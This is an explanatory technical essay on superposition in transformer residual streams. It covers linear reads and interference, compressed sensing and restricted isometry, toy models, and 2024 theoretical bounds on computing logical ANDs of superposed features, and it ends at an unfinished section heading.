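# Do superposition capacity limits constrain what later transformer layers can read from earlier ones?

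## How transformer layers share and read one vector

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. Each token's vector is called its residual stream. Its length, d, is the same at every layer. For example, d is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and tens of thousands in some large models. A later layer can use what an earlier layer computed about a token only if that information is in those d numbers.

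Many researchers believe that the vector carries far more than d separate pieces of information, which is possible only if the pieces overlap. Overlap makes each piece harder to read cleanly, and each transformer layer starts reading with a very simple operation. This may limit how much later layers can read from what earlier layers wrote.

### The residual stream as a running sum

The usual account of the residual stream comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, work done at the AI company Anthropic. A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of several heads working side by side, and it carries information from one token to another. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) consists of many neurons and works on each token separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their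 output back to it. At any depth the vector x is therefore a plain sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out in this form:

x = token embedding + position embedding + outputs of all earlier heads and neurons

The two embeddings are the starting vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position in the text (some models handle position differently and drop the second). At a single token, a later layer receives only this sum from the earlier layers. Information about other tokens arrives through attention, but the heads read it from those tokens' own residual streams, so it too has passed through a vector of length d. Anything in the sum stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would erase what the neurons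 read.

They also expected the space to be in heavy demand. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. These counts make crowding plausible but don't establish how much there is, because many neurons may carry nothing on a given input, or much the same information as their neighbours.

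### Three linear reads

The basic operation is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If one vector is a fixed set of weights and the other is x, the dot product measures how far x extends in the direction of the weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for every component, and each begins with a dot product.

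An MLP neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out. It computes w_in · x, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function g, and adds g(w_in · x) w_out to the stream. A common textbook choice for g is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

An attention head reads twice. To decide where to look, it multiplies the current token's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the vector of each token up to and including the current one by a matrix W_K to get a key. A matrix multiplication is just a batch of dot products, one for each row (in some notations, column) of weights. The score for looking from token s to token t is

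score(s, t) = (W_Q xₛ) · (W_K xₜ) / √d_h

where d_h is the length of the query and key, often 64 or 128. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. To decide what to bring back, the head multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by a third matrix, W_V, to get a "value", averages these with the softmax weights, and maps the result back up to length d.

Current models also normalise the vector before each layer by rescaling it to a standard size, which multiplies every reading by the same factor. Some versions of normalisation also subtract the average of the coordinates from each coordinate.

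A transformer layer is nonlinear as a whole, even though it starts with a linear step. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to the common talk of linear reads for this reason, and notes that an MLP with enough neurons can compute very complicated functions of x. This matters for claims about capacity because a layer may still recover information that a single dot product reads poorly, by combining the results of thousands of them. But the layer can read the vector only through these dot products. It has no built-in step that searches through possible explanations of the vector before the first multiplication.

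### Features and interference

A feature is a property of the input that has a value, such as whether the text is in French or how positive its sentiment is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not a model represents it. Most features are zero on a given input. If a model represents m features and k of them are active at once, this sparsity means that k is much smaller than m.

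The standard assumption about how models store features is linear representation. Each feature j has a direction in the stream, its representation vector aⱼ, and the vector for a text is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value zⱼ:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption in roughly this form. It holds for many features but fails for some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes among the counterexamples days of the week, which some models arrange on a circle. The accuracy of a linear reading also depends heavily on which feature it targets. The survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear readings distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" pieces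 from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. The opening illustration of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows three features in three dimensions with no overlap. In superposition, a model represents m features in d dimensions with m > d, so some of their directions must overlap. Something like this is visible in large models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's models, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the stream, based on how much that direction raises the chance that the model will produce the token now or later. There are more of these directions than dimensions, and only a relatively small number are strongly active at a time. They make up only part of what the stream holds, so k, the number of features active at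 once, could be much larger for the stream as a whole.

Now suppose a later layer needs the value of feature i. It takes the dot product of x with some probe vector bᵢ, the direction it uses for reading, which need not equal the direction of writing. Substituting the sum for x gives

bᵢ · x = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all j other than i

If the probe is scaled so that bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, the first term is the feature's true value. The other terms are interference, each equal to another feature's value times the overlap between that feature's direction and the probe. Inactive features have zⱼ = 0 and add no interference, which is why sparsity helps. Positive overlaps raise the reading and negative ones lower it.

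Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's representation vector. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions in a plane are not at right angles. If a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) still reads "cat" perfectly, giving exactly 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy". Perfect reading of every feature becomes impossible once features outnumber dimensions. For m features, the overlaps bᵢ · aⱼ between probes and representation vectors form an m × m matrix. Perfect reading requires ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which is a matrix of rank m. A matrix built from d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d, so some interference always remains when m is greater than d.

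For two directions chosen at random, Wang notes, the squared overlap averages exactly 1/d, so a typical overlap in GPT-2 small is about 0.036. If a hundred other active features each had value 1 and every overlap had the same sign, interference would shift a reading by 3.6, far more than a true value of 1. With random signs, the shift would be around 0.36. In the trained models that Wang mapped, between 70% and 89% of pairs of writing and reading attention heads align either far more or far less than expected by chance. The pairs that align far less may help limit interference, but the map is based only on weights and cannot show how much interference occurs on real text.

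Interference affects different kinds of reads differently. A neuron's function g can discard a small unwanted reading, at least if it is negative. Queries, keys and values have no such filter. An attention score multiplies two sums, one from each token, so k active features at each token produce k² products, and only a few of these may express the relation the head has learned to match. Softmax then suppresses low scores relative to high ones, but it acts on the total score and cannot separate out the part due to interference.

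Garg and colleagues call a set of features linearly accessible if fixed probe vectors can recover all their values to within an error ε. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for routinely confusing linear accessibility with linear representation. The difference matters because guaranteeing linear access takes more dimensions than storing the features does. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value that accurately.

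### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case fits on paper. Shi and colleagues work through a version of it, and the small networks of Elhage and colleagues arrive at the same arrangement in training. Let d = 2 and m = 3, and place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Use the same three vectors as probes, and let every active feature have the value 1.

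| Active features | Vector x | Readings of 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When three features share two dimensions and only one is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the result is exact. When two are active at equal strength, each reduces the other's reading to half its true value. If their strengths differ, the weaker feature can be lost entirely. For example, if feature 1 has the value 1 and feature 2 has the value 0.25, feature 2 reads −0.25, which the ReLU sets to zero.

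A better probe would not remove this interference. The three directions sum to zero, so any probe that reads 1 on feature 1 must have overlaps with the other two that add up to −1. The symmetric choice gives each an overlap of −1/2. Another choice could reduce one overlap to 0, but the other would then be −1.

A nonlinear procedure can do much better by subtracting the smallest of the three readings from all of them and multiplying the results by two thirds. For readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, this gives the correct values of 1, 1 and 0, and it is also correct for the unequal pair. It works for any one or two active features, provided no value is negative. No fixed dot product can do the same, because which reading is smallest changes with the input. In this case, then, the vector holds information that the linear reading doesn't recover.

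When three features are active, their vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder of any kind can tell the two cases apart.

These failures may be rare enough to tolerate. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, and all three on one in a million. A network that stored only two of the features, each on its own axis, would miss the third on 1% of inputs, so sharing the plane is better as long as the features are rarely active together.

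### New combinations of familiar features

Whether features occur together depends on the data, and a model may face inputs unlike its training data. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has seen "black dog" and "white cat" in training and should also handle "black cat".

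Interference could plausibly cause a model to fail on new combinations of features. Training penalises overlap between features that often occur together, but does little to discourage it between features that never do. A new combination can then activate two features whose overlap was harmless only because they had never been active together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the model can't rely on familiar co-occurrence and has to read the features without interference. Lu and colleagues hypothesise that this kind of interference explains errors that language models make on unfamiliar combinations.

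A later layer could also fail on a new combination of two features because it never learned what to do when they appear together, even if it reads both perfectly. The error in the output would look the same. And even if a proof shows that some set of k features must interfere badly, that set may not occur in ordinary text. Do the limits of linear reading restrict what later layers can use of what earlier layers wrote, and do they cause the failures on new combinations?

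## What compressed sensing and toy models established by 2022

Mathematicians worked out how to recover sparse information from too few numbers before anyone asked the question about transformers. Suppose a scanner takes d measurements of a signal that consists of m unknown numbers, z₁ to zₘ, where m is much larger than d. If each measurement is a fixed weighted sum of the unknowns, then

x = Az

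This equation also describes the sum of feature directions in the residual stream. The measurements correspond to the vector x, the unknowns to the feature values, and the columns of A to the representation vectors. Because there are fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many solutions fit the same measurements. Compressed sensing is the theory of how to find the right one when at most k unknowns are nonzero.

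### Searching for the sparsest explanation

*Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2004) starts from a surprising experiment in medical imaging. The researchers sampled the frequencies of a test image along 22 lines, which left most frequencies unmeasured. Setting the missing frequencies to zero, a common approach, gave an image with severe artefacts. They then looked among all images that matched the samples for the one with the least total variation (roughly, the least change between neighbouring pixels), and this reproduced the original exactly.

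For a signal that is itself sparse, the direct approach is to try every small set of unknowns and check whether it could have produced the measurements. This quickly becomes hopeless. With 100 unknowns, there are more than 10²³ sets of 25. Candes and colleagues used basis pursuit instead. Among all lists z that satisfy Az = x, basis pursuit chooses the one with the smallest total size,

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|

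Computers can solve this kind of problem efficiently. The solution usually has many entries that are exactly zero, and in most cases it is the one the exhaustive search would find.

The three directions at 120 degrees sum to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three features leaves x unchanged. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, any values of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) produce the same x. If no value can be negative, the total is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct values, (1, 1, 0). The nonlinear procedure that succeeded in that example, subtracting the smallest reading from all three, is basis pursuit for nonnegative values. If values can be negative, basis pursuit incorrectly returns (0, 0, −1), which produces the same x with only one active feature.

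How many dimensions does the search need? The 2004 theorem covers any given signal and a random choice of frequencies, and its guarantee holds with high probability. In the accompanying tests, on signals of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, recovery succeeded more than 90% of the time when there were at least eight measurements per nonzero entry. A stronger guarantee followed from Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*. For nearly every matrix A with random entries, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse signal exactly, as long as d is at least a constant times

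k log(m/k)

The number of dimensions needed depends much more on how many features are active at once (k) than on how many are possible (m), because m enters only through the logarithm. With m = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the formula gives about 920, before the constant factor. Doubling m adds only about 70, while doubling k adds about 780.

*Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, 2006) reached a similar conclusion for signals that are only approximately sparse. Fixed measurements are almost as good as measurements that adapt to the signal. In one standard case, adapting them can at best halve the worst-case error. However, Donoho notes that the measurements "must be processed nonlinearly", and Donoho and Tanner (2006) call basis pursuit a "highly non-linear reconstruction technique". Earlier layers can therefore write each feature to the residual stream along a fixed direction with little loss of accuracy,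 but the theory assumes that later layers can run a sophisticated nonlinear decoder.

### Restricted isometry

The directions have to be suitable too. *Decoding by Linear Programming* defines a measure of how suitable they are. For each group size s, let δₛ be the smallest number such that, for every group of at most s features and every choice of their values,

(1 − δₛ) × (sum of squared values) ≤ (squared length of x) ≤ (1 + δₛ) × (sum of squared values)

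If the directions were perpendicular and of length 1, δₛ would be zero. The restricted isometry condition requires δₛ to be small, which means that every small group of directions is close to perpendicular. A few features therefore can't cancel out or add up to something much too long. Large groups can still cancel, and some group always does when m is greater than d.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, two different k-sparse signals cannot produce the same x. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and map to zero, which the condition rules out. Basis pursuit needs a somewhat stronger condition, and δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1 is enough. For the three directions in a plane, δ₂ is 0.5 and δ₃ is 1, because all three can cancel. If values can be negative, the plane therefore allows unique recovery of one active feature but not of two.

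Some earlier guarantees relied only on the largest overlap between any two directions. When d is comparable to m, they covered about √d nonzero entries, while restricted isometry covers nearly d, up to logarithmic factors. Restricted isometry also limits the effect of noise in x. Candes and colleagues show that the error in the recovered signal is at most a constant times the length of the noise (about 8.8 under one version of the condition). This is useful for neural networks because their activations are unlikely to be exact sums of a few features. Random matrices meet the condition, but a trained network's directions may not, and Shi and colleagues point out that this has to be checked before applying the guarantee.

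### Small networks that learn to overlap features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues asked whether a neural network would learn to store more features than it has dimensions. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so they made up the features themselves. Each input is a list z of m feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to d numbers and tries to rebuild it:

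x = Wz, then z′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), so that z′ = ReLU(WᵀWz + b)

The columns of W are the representation vectors. The decoder uses the transpose of the same matrix (Wᵀ), so each feature's representation vector is also its probe. The bias b adds one learned number to each reading. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared difference between z′ and z, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important.

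How the network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and drops the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions also store more features in overlapping directions as sparsity grows. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

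Elhage and colleagues explained this by splitting the training error by the number of active features. When features are very sparse, nearly all inputs have one active feature or none, so overlaps between features cause error mainly in the outputs for inactive features. On these inputs, negative interference adds no error because the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias does the same for small positive interference by pushing it below zero.

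The bias also lowers the readings of active features. Neighbouring unit vectors in a pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31. For a feature with value 1 to be read correctly while its neighbours read as zero, the network would need a bias of about −0.45 and vectors with a squared length of about 1.45. A feature with value 0.3 would then also read as zero. The trained networks instead had a slightly negative bias and some remaining interference.

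The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features within each set always occurred together. The network made the features within each set nearly perpendicular to one another, so the overlaps were between features from different sets. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. If two opposite features did occur together at equal strength, they would cancel, and the network would fail on that combination.

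Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated some of the main results. Redwood found that the boundaries between dropping a feature, overlapping it with others and giving it its own dimension look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", though they were more confident about superposition itself than about the neat geometry.

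### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues analyse a case that can be solved exactly. Two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. One dimension stores both, with directions 1 and −1, so x = z₁ − z₂. One decoder estimates z₁ as ReLU(x) and z₂ as ReLU(−x). It is correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case x = 0, and the decoder estimates both as 0. The unexplained share of each feature's variance is p/(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser.

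A linear decoder can multiply x by a constant and add another constant. Its best estimate of feature 1 is p + x/2. For sparse features, this gives about ½ when only feature 1 is active and about −½ when only feature 2 is active, but the correct values are 1 and 0. Greater sparsity makes these errors rarer, but it reduces the feature's variance at the same rate. The linear decoder therefore leaves half the variance unexplained at any level of sparsity.

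| Probability that a feature is active | Variance unexplained by the ReLU decoder | Variance unexplained by the best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

The ReLU decoder is worse than the linear decoder when features are active more than a third of the time, and far better when they are rare. Two MLP neurons could implement the ReLU decoder directly, while the queries, keys and values of an attention head are closer to the linear decoder. When a linear probe reads a feature poorly, that doesn't show that the feature is missing or that an MLP layer can't use it.

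### From linear representation to linear access

Elhage and colleagues list making features "linearly accessible" as one advantage of linear representations. If a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can "select it" with its input weights, so that the feature consistently excites or inhibits the neuron. This is clearly true when the directions are perpendicular. When they overlap, the features interfere with each other, which Elhage and colleagues treated as a drawback that sparsity could make worth accepting. But they didn't work out how many dimensions a layer needs to keep the interference acceptable, and they only assumed that linearly represented features would be linearly accessible.

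*Toy Models of Superposition* cites, among other facts in support of superposition, that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. This concerns only the overlap between pairs of directions, but interference adds up over all the active features.

The other is compressed sensing, where the difficulty is the decoder. Elhage and colleagues write that compressed sensing algorithms are "much more powerful than our toy model", which has one linear step and one nonlinearity. In an appendix, they prove that if W satisfies restricted isometry and the network reconstructs its inputs accurately enough, d must be at least a constant times k log(m/k). An accurate toy network would itself give a sparse recovery algorithm, so limits on all such algorithms apply to it. But meeting this bound doesn't guarantee that the network can reconstruct its inputs,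 because basis pursuit may succeed with about k log(m/k) dimensions where a single layer fails.

A rough calculation shows how much less reliable a single dot product can be than a sparse search. Suppose a million features have random directions in 2,000 dimensions, and 100 of them are active with value 1. This is about twice as many dimensions as k log(m/k), so a sparse search may well succeed. A single dot product picks up interference with a typical size of √(100/2,000), or about 0.22. If a neuron detects a feature by checking whether its reading exceeds 0.5, it gives a false positive on about 1.3% of inputs. The feature is active on only 0.01% of inputs, so more than 99% of detections are false. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts false positives to about 3 in 100,000 inputs, but the neuron then misses the feature a third of the time it is active. Learned directions and probes could do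 better than random ones, especially for the features that matter most. Still, basis pursuit avoids much of this problem because it solves for all the features together, finding one combination that accounts for the whole vector.

Some evidence suggests that this limitation also matters for learned decoders. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply the k log(m/k) formula to the widths of real models, leaving out the constant. They also discuss a proof that sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to extract features from activations, fall short of optimal sparse recovery. The autoencoders read features with one linear step and a ReLU, like the first half of a simple MLP layer. Decoders with an extra layer recover more. A transformer might likewise spread a search over several layers, but then the next layer could not read the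 feature in a single step. Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 that linear access for every sparse input takes more dimensions than compressed sensing.

The formula also allows fewer features when each one is active with a fixed probability p, as in the toy networks. The number of active features k is then about pm, so adding features also adds interference. Elhage and colleagues note that the possible number of features grows only in proportion to d in this case. At p = 0.1%, the bound allows around 145 features per dimension, again ignoring the constant factor.

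The main toy-network experiments test whether a decoder can reproduce features that the researchers supplied. A later transformer layer may not need such accurate values, but it may need to combine features, which could make small errors grow. Elhage and colleagues went beyond reproducing features by training networks to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were sparse enough, individual neurons helped compute the absolute values of several features. The experiment didn't establish how many new features a layer can compute this way, a question that theorists took up in 2024.

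## 2024: computing with superposed features in MLP layers

An MLP layer detects which features are active, combines them into new features, and writes the results for later layers to read. In 2024 two groups of theorists worked out how many neurons this takes when features outnumber dimensions. Both studied features that are either present (1) or absent (0) and used logical AND as the basic operation. For example, the AND of "black" and "cat" is a new feature that is active only when both are active.

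For a fixed k, the number of dimensions needed to store such features grows only with log m. Computing with them is harder, because a neuron that serves many combinations must read many features and picks up a small error from each. Its output then feeds the next layer, which adds its own errors. The weights must also encode which combinations to compute, which uses some of their capacity even if every feature is read without error.

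### One layer, every pair

A single neuron can compute the AND of two features, since ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) equals 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair this way takes one neuron per pair. There are about m²/2 pairs of m features, so a thousand features would need about half a million neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to compute the ANDs of pairs of features with far fewer neurons. In the simplest case, the features are not superposed, and the layer receives each feature's value as a separate input. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. It outputs the number of its active inputs minus one, or zero if it has none, so it fires only when at least two are active. Its output doesn't show which two, but averaging the outputs of all the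 neurons connected to two particular features gives the AND of those features.

For example, if each of 10,000 neurons is connected to each input with probability 5%, two given inputs share about 25 neurons. If five inputs are active in total, the average over those shared neurons is as follows:

| Active inputs | Output of a shared neuron | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| both members of the pair, and three others | 1, plus 1 for each other active input it is connected to | 1.15 |
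| one member of the pair, and four others | 1 for each other active input it is connected to | 0.20 |
| five others only | above 0 only if it is connected to at least two of them | 0.02 |

A threshold of about 0.6 separates the first row from the other two for a typical pair. With 1,000 inputs, these 10,000 neurons represent 499,500 ANDs, or about 50 per neuron. The averages in the table don't depend on the number of inputs, but more inputs mean more pairs, and some pairs will by chance share very few neurons. The layer needs extra neurons so that even the pair sharing the fewest still shares enough.

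In the proof, d is both the number of neurons and the length of the vector, and each input connects to each neuron with probability (log m)²/√d. Two inputs then share about (log m)⁴ neurons, while three share only about (log m)⁶/√d. Most of the interference comes from neurons connected to a third active input, so it shrinks as the layer gets wider. For fixed k, about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons are enough to make every AND readable to within ε whenever at most k features are active.

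This width grows more slowly than any power of m, but it is still very large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion when m is a million. A naive layer with one neuron per pair would need 500 billion neurons. With ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε² multiplies the 25 billion by 100, which makes the shared layer larger than the naive one. The theorem shows that the shared layer is smaller when m is large enough, but it doesn't establish this at the size of any existing model.

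When the inputs are superposed, as they are in a residual stream, the layer no longer has direct access to each feature. Hänni and colleagues replace each connection with a probe for the feature, so a neuron's input weights become the sum of the probes for all the features on its list. The neuron therefore also receives the reading error of every feature on the list, active or not. As a rough estimate, if each reading is off by about 1/√d and each neuron reads about m/√d features, errors with random signs add up to about √m/d^0.75, which is small only if d is well above m^(2/3). The abstract gives this same figure, up to logarithmic factors, while the theorem in the body of the paper gives the smaller width √m/ε². For a million features, leaving out logarithms and ε, the abstract's width is 10,000 neurons and the theorem's is 1,000, both far smaller than the 500 billion pairs of features.

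*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more usable numbers for a simpler layer, in which every AND has its own threshold unit and the only question is how many dimensions the shared vector needs. The features have random directions, and a random set of k is active. Each unit adds the readings of its two features, which gives 0, 1 or 2 plus interference, and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. For a million features with 100 active, the paper's formulas give between about 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions, compared with about 920, before a constant factor, for compressed sensing.

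The range reflects the choice of threshold and the definition of success. A threshold above the midpoint of 1.5 works better because far more pairs have one active member than two, which creates more chances for a false alarm. Making all the ANDs correct with high probability takes fewer dimensions than making the average number of errors go to zero. The ANDs share readings, so one unusually bad reading can cause many errors at once, and these rare cases raise the average even when nearly every input is free of errors. If k is very small compared with m, these choices change the required width by a factor of eight, from 2k log m to 16k log m.

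### Errors that grow with depth

A single layer can tolerate a reading of 0.9 where the true value is 1, but a deep network may not, because errors can grow from layer to layer. Suppose every feature arrives with an error of up to 0.01 and a layer computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1). The errors of the two inputs can add, so the result may be off by 0.02. If the next layer combines two such results, the error can reach 0.04. After six layers it can reach 0.64, which is too large to distinguish 0 from 1. Interference between the new features adds more error at every layer.

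One solution is to compute the whole circuit in a single layer. Hänni and colleagues show that a bias of −(n − 1) makes the same kind of layer compute ANDs of n features, and that sums of these ANDs can express any shallow logical circuit. But the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth, so for deep circuits they alternate AND layers with correction layers, which only rewrite the same features with less error.

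A correction layer assigns each feature to a random set of about √d coordinates, with random signs. Each coordinate adds up the readings of the features assigned to it. Few features are active, so the correct sum is usually −1, 0 or 1, and a function built from ReLUs can round the noisy sum to the nearest of these. For values between 0 and 1, for instance,

2 ReLU(r − ¼) − 2 ReLU(r − ¾)

turns every reading r below ¼ into exactly 0 and every reading above ¾ into exactly 1. The rounded coordinates form a fresh code for the same features. Its readings are still slightly wrong, because two random sets of √d coordinates out of d share about one, and this leaves an overlap of about 1/√d. But this error no longer depends on how much error came in.

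Rounding fails if too much error reaches a coordinate. Each coordinate receives input from about m/√d features, so reading errors of size ε with random signs add up to about ε√m/d^(1/4), which has to stay well below ½. The preceding AND layer leaves errors of about 1/√d at best, so the scheme works as long as m is below about d^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors. A network of width d can therefore emulate a circuit with about d^1.5 gates at each level, using two network layers per circuit level.

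Hänni and colleagues state the width as m^(2/3)k², again with logarithmic factors, and the guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays sparse throughout. The factor k² removes much of the practical gain, because the network is narrower than the circuit only when m exceeds k⁶, which is a million for k = 10 and a trillion for k = 100. The argument for deep circuits is also only a proof sketch, and Shi and colleagues describe its supporting material as a draft. The sketch gives good reason to think that correction can stop errors from accumulating, but the exponent is less well established than the single-layer result.

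### Counting weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limits on what any network can do, whereas the constructions only show what some network can do. They considered an architecture that must be able to compute any requested list of m′ ANDs in the requested order, where m′ is the number of new features. Only the weights change from one list to the next.

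Two different lists are different functions, so they need different weights. There are m′! ways to order m′ ANDs, and the weights therefore have to hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million ANDs this comes to about 18.5 million bits, even before counting the choice of pairs. A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of d² bits. It follows that

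d ≥ constant × √(m′ log m′)

and, turned around, that a network of width d can compute at most about d²/log d new features.

The limit still holds if the network makes mistakes. Adler and Shavit choose a large set of functions, any two of which differ on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. A network that is right on most inputs can match only one function in the set, so each function still needs its own setting of the weights. The test inputs have to be the m′ pairs on the list. Otherwise, as Shi and colleagues note, a network that always outputs zero could score well, since most pairs of features aren't on the list. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound is weaker, and with errors allowed it falls to about m′ bits.

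Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights. At 8 useful bits per weight, the counting argument allows at most about 1.9 million ANDs per layer, or more than 600 per neuron. This generous limit doesn't come from interference, since it would also apply to a network that read every feature perfectly. It also doesn't restrict a network built for one particular function. The result therefore shows that computing needs far more room than storing, but not that later layers have trouble reading what earlier layers wrote.

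Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. It writes each feature to a small random set of coordinates and reads it by averaging over them. The average is at least 1 for an active feature and close to 0 for an inactive one, so a threshold of ½ recovers every value exactly. The network then gives each AND its own random set of coordinates, called a channel, and routes both input features there. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a signal only if both features are active. Because channels overlap slightly, some unwanted activity remains, and another round of reading and rewriting spreads it out until a threshold can remove it. Every stage ends with exact zeros and ones, so any number of stages can run in sequence without accumulating error.

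Features that appear in many ANDs would activate too many channels, so for any feature in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs (about 32 when m′ is a million), the network uses reusable codes closer to the random connections of Hänni and colleagues. The basic construction allows only two active features at a time. Allowing k active features multiplies the required width by about k × 2ᵏ × log m. For k = 10, the first two factors alone come to 10,240, and for k = 100 the guarantee has no practical use.

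### Why one construction reaches d^1.5 and the other almost d²

The table leaves out logarithmic factors, which are large in most rows.

| Task | Width | Inputs covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDs of all pairs of m separate features | 1/ε² | at most k active, k fixed | Hänni and colleagues |
| ANDs of all pairs of m superposed features | √m/ε² | at most k active, k fixed | Hänni and colleagues |
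| Deep circuit with m gates per level | m^(2/3)k² | nearly all inputs that keep the circuit sparse | Hänni and colleagues |
| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | √m′ | at most 2 active | Adler and Shavit |

One explanation for the gap between d^1.5 and d² is that the two constructions pass different kinds of values between stages. The deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues pass on approximate values that a fixed dot product can read. When features far outnumber dimensions, these readings can't all have errors below about 1/√d, and the correction layer can absorb errors of that size only while m stays below d^1.5. Adler and Shavit threshold at every stage and pass on exact values, so the limit on linear readings doesn't apply to their construction.

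Shi and colleagues object that exact readout alone can't reconcile the rates. If every linear reading of a 0-or-1 feature is within ε < ½ of the true value, a threshold at ½ makes it exact too. They also point out that the tasks differ. The layer that computes all pairs has a fixed task, so nobody has to specify a list of pairs. It therefore needs a width of only √m to compute about m²/2 new features, which would violate Adler and Shavit's limit if the limit applied to fixed tasks. The results also differ in depth, sparsity and which inputs they cover.

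The objection seems right, since the account explains why one particular proof stops at d^1.5 but doesn't show that every network with approximate readings must stop there. How the codes spread their errors may matter as much. With a million features and a width of 20,000, the sparse code of Adler and Shavit would put each feature on about 20 coordinates (ignoring constant factors), and about 98% of pairs would share none. Most inactive features would then read exactly zero, and a few would be off by a larger amount. The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues would use about 140 coordinates per feature, and a typical pair would share one, so most readings would have small errors. As m grows, these small, widespread errors add up faster than larger errors in a few readings.

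### Whether training finds such solutions

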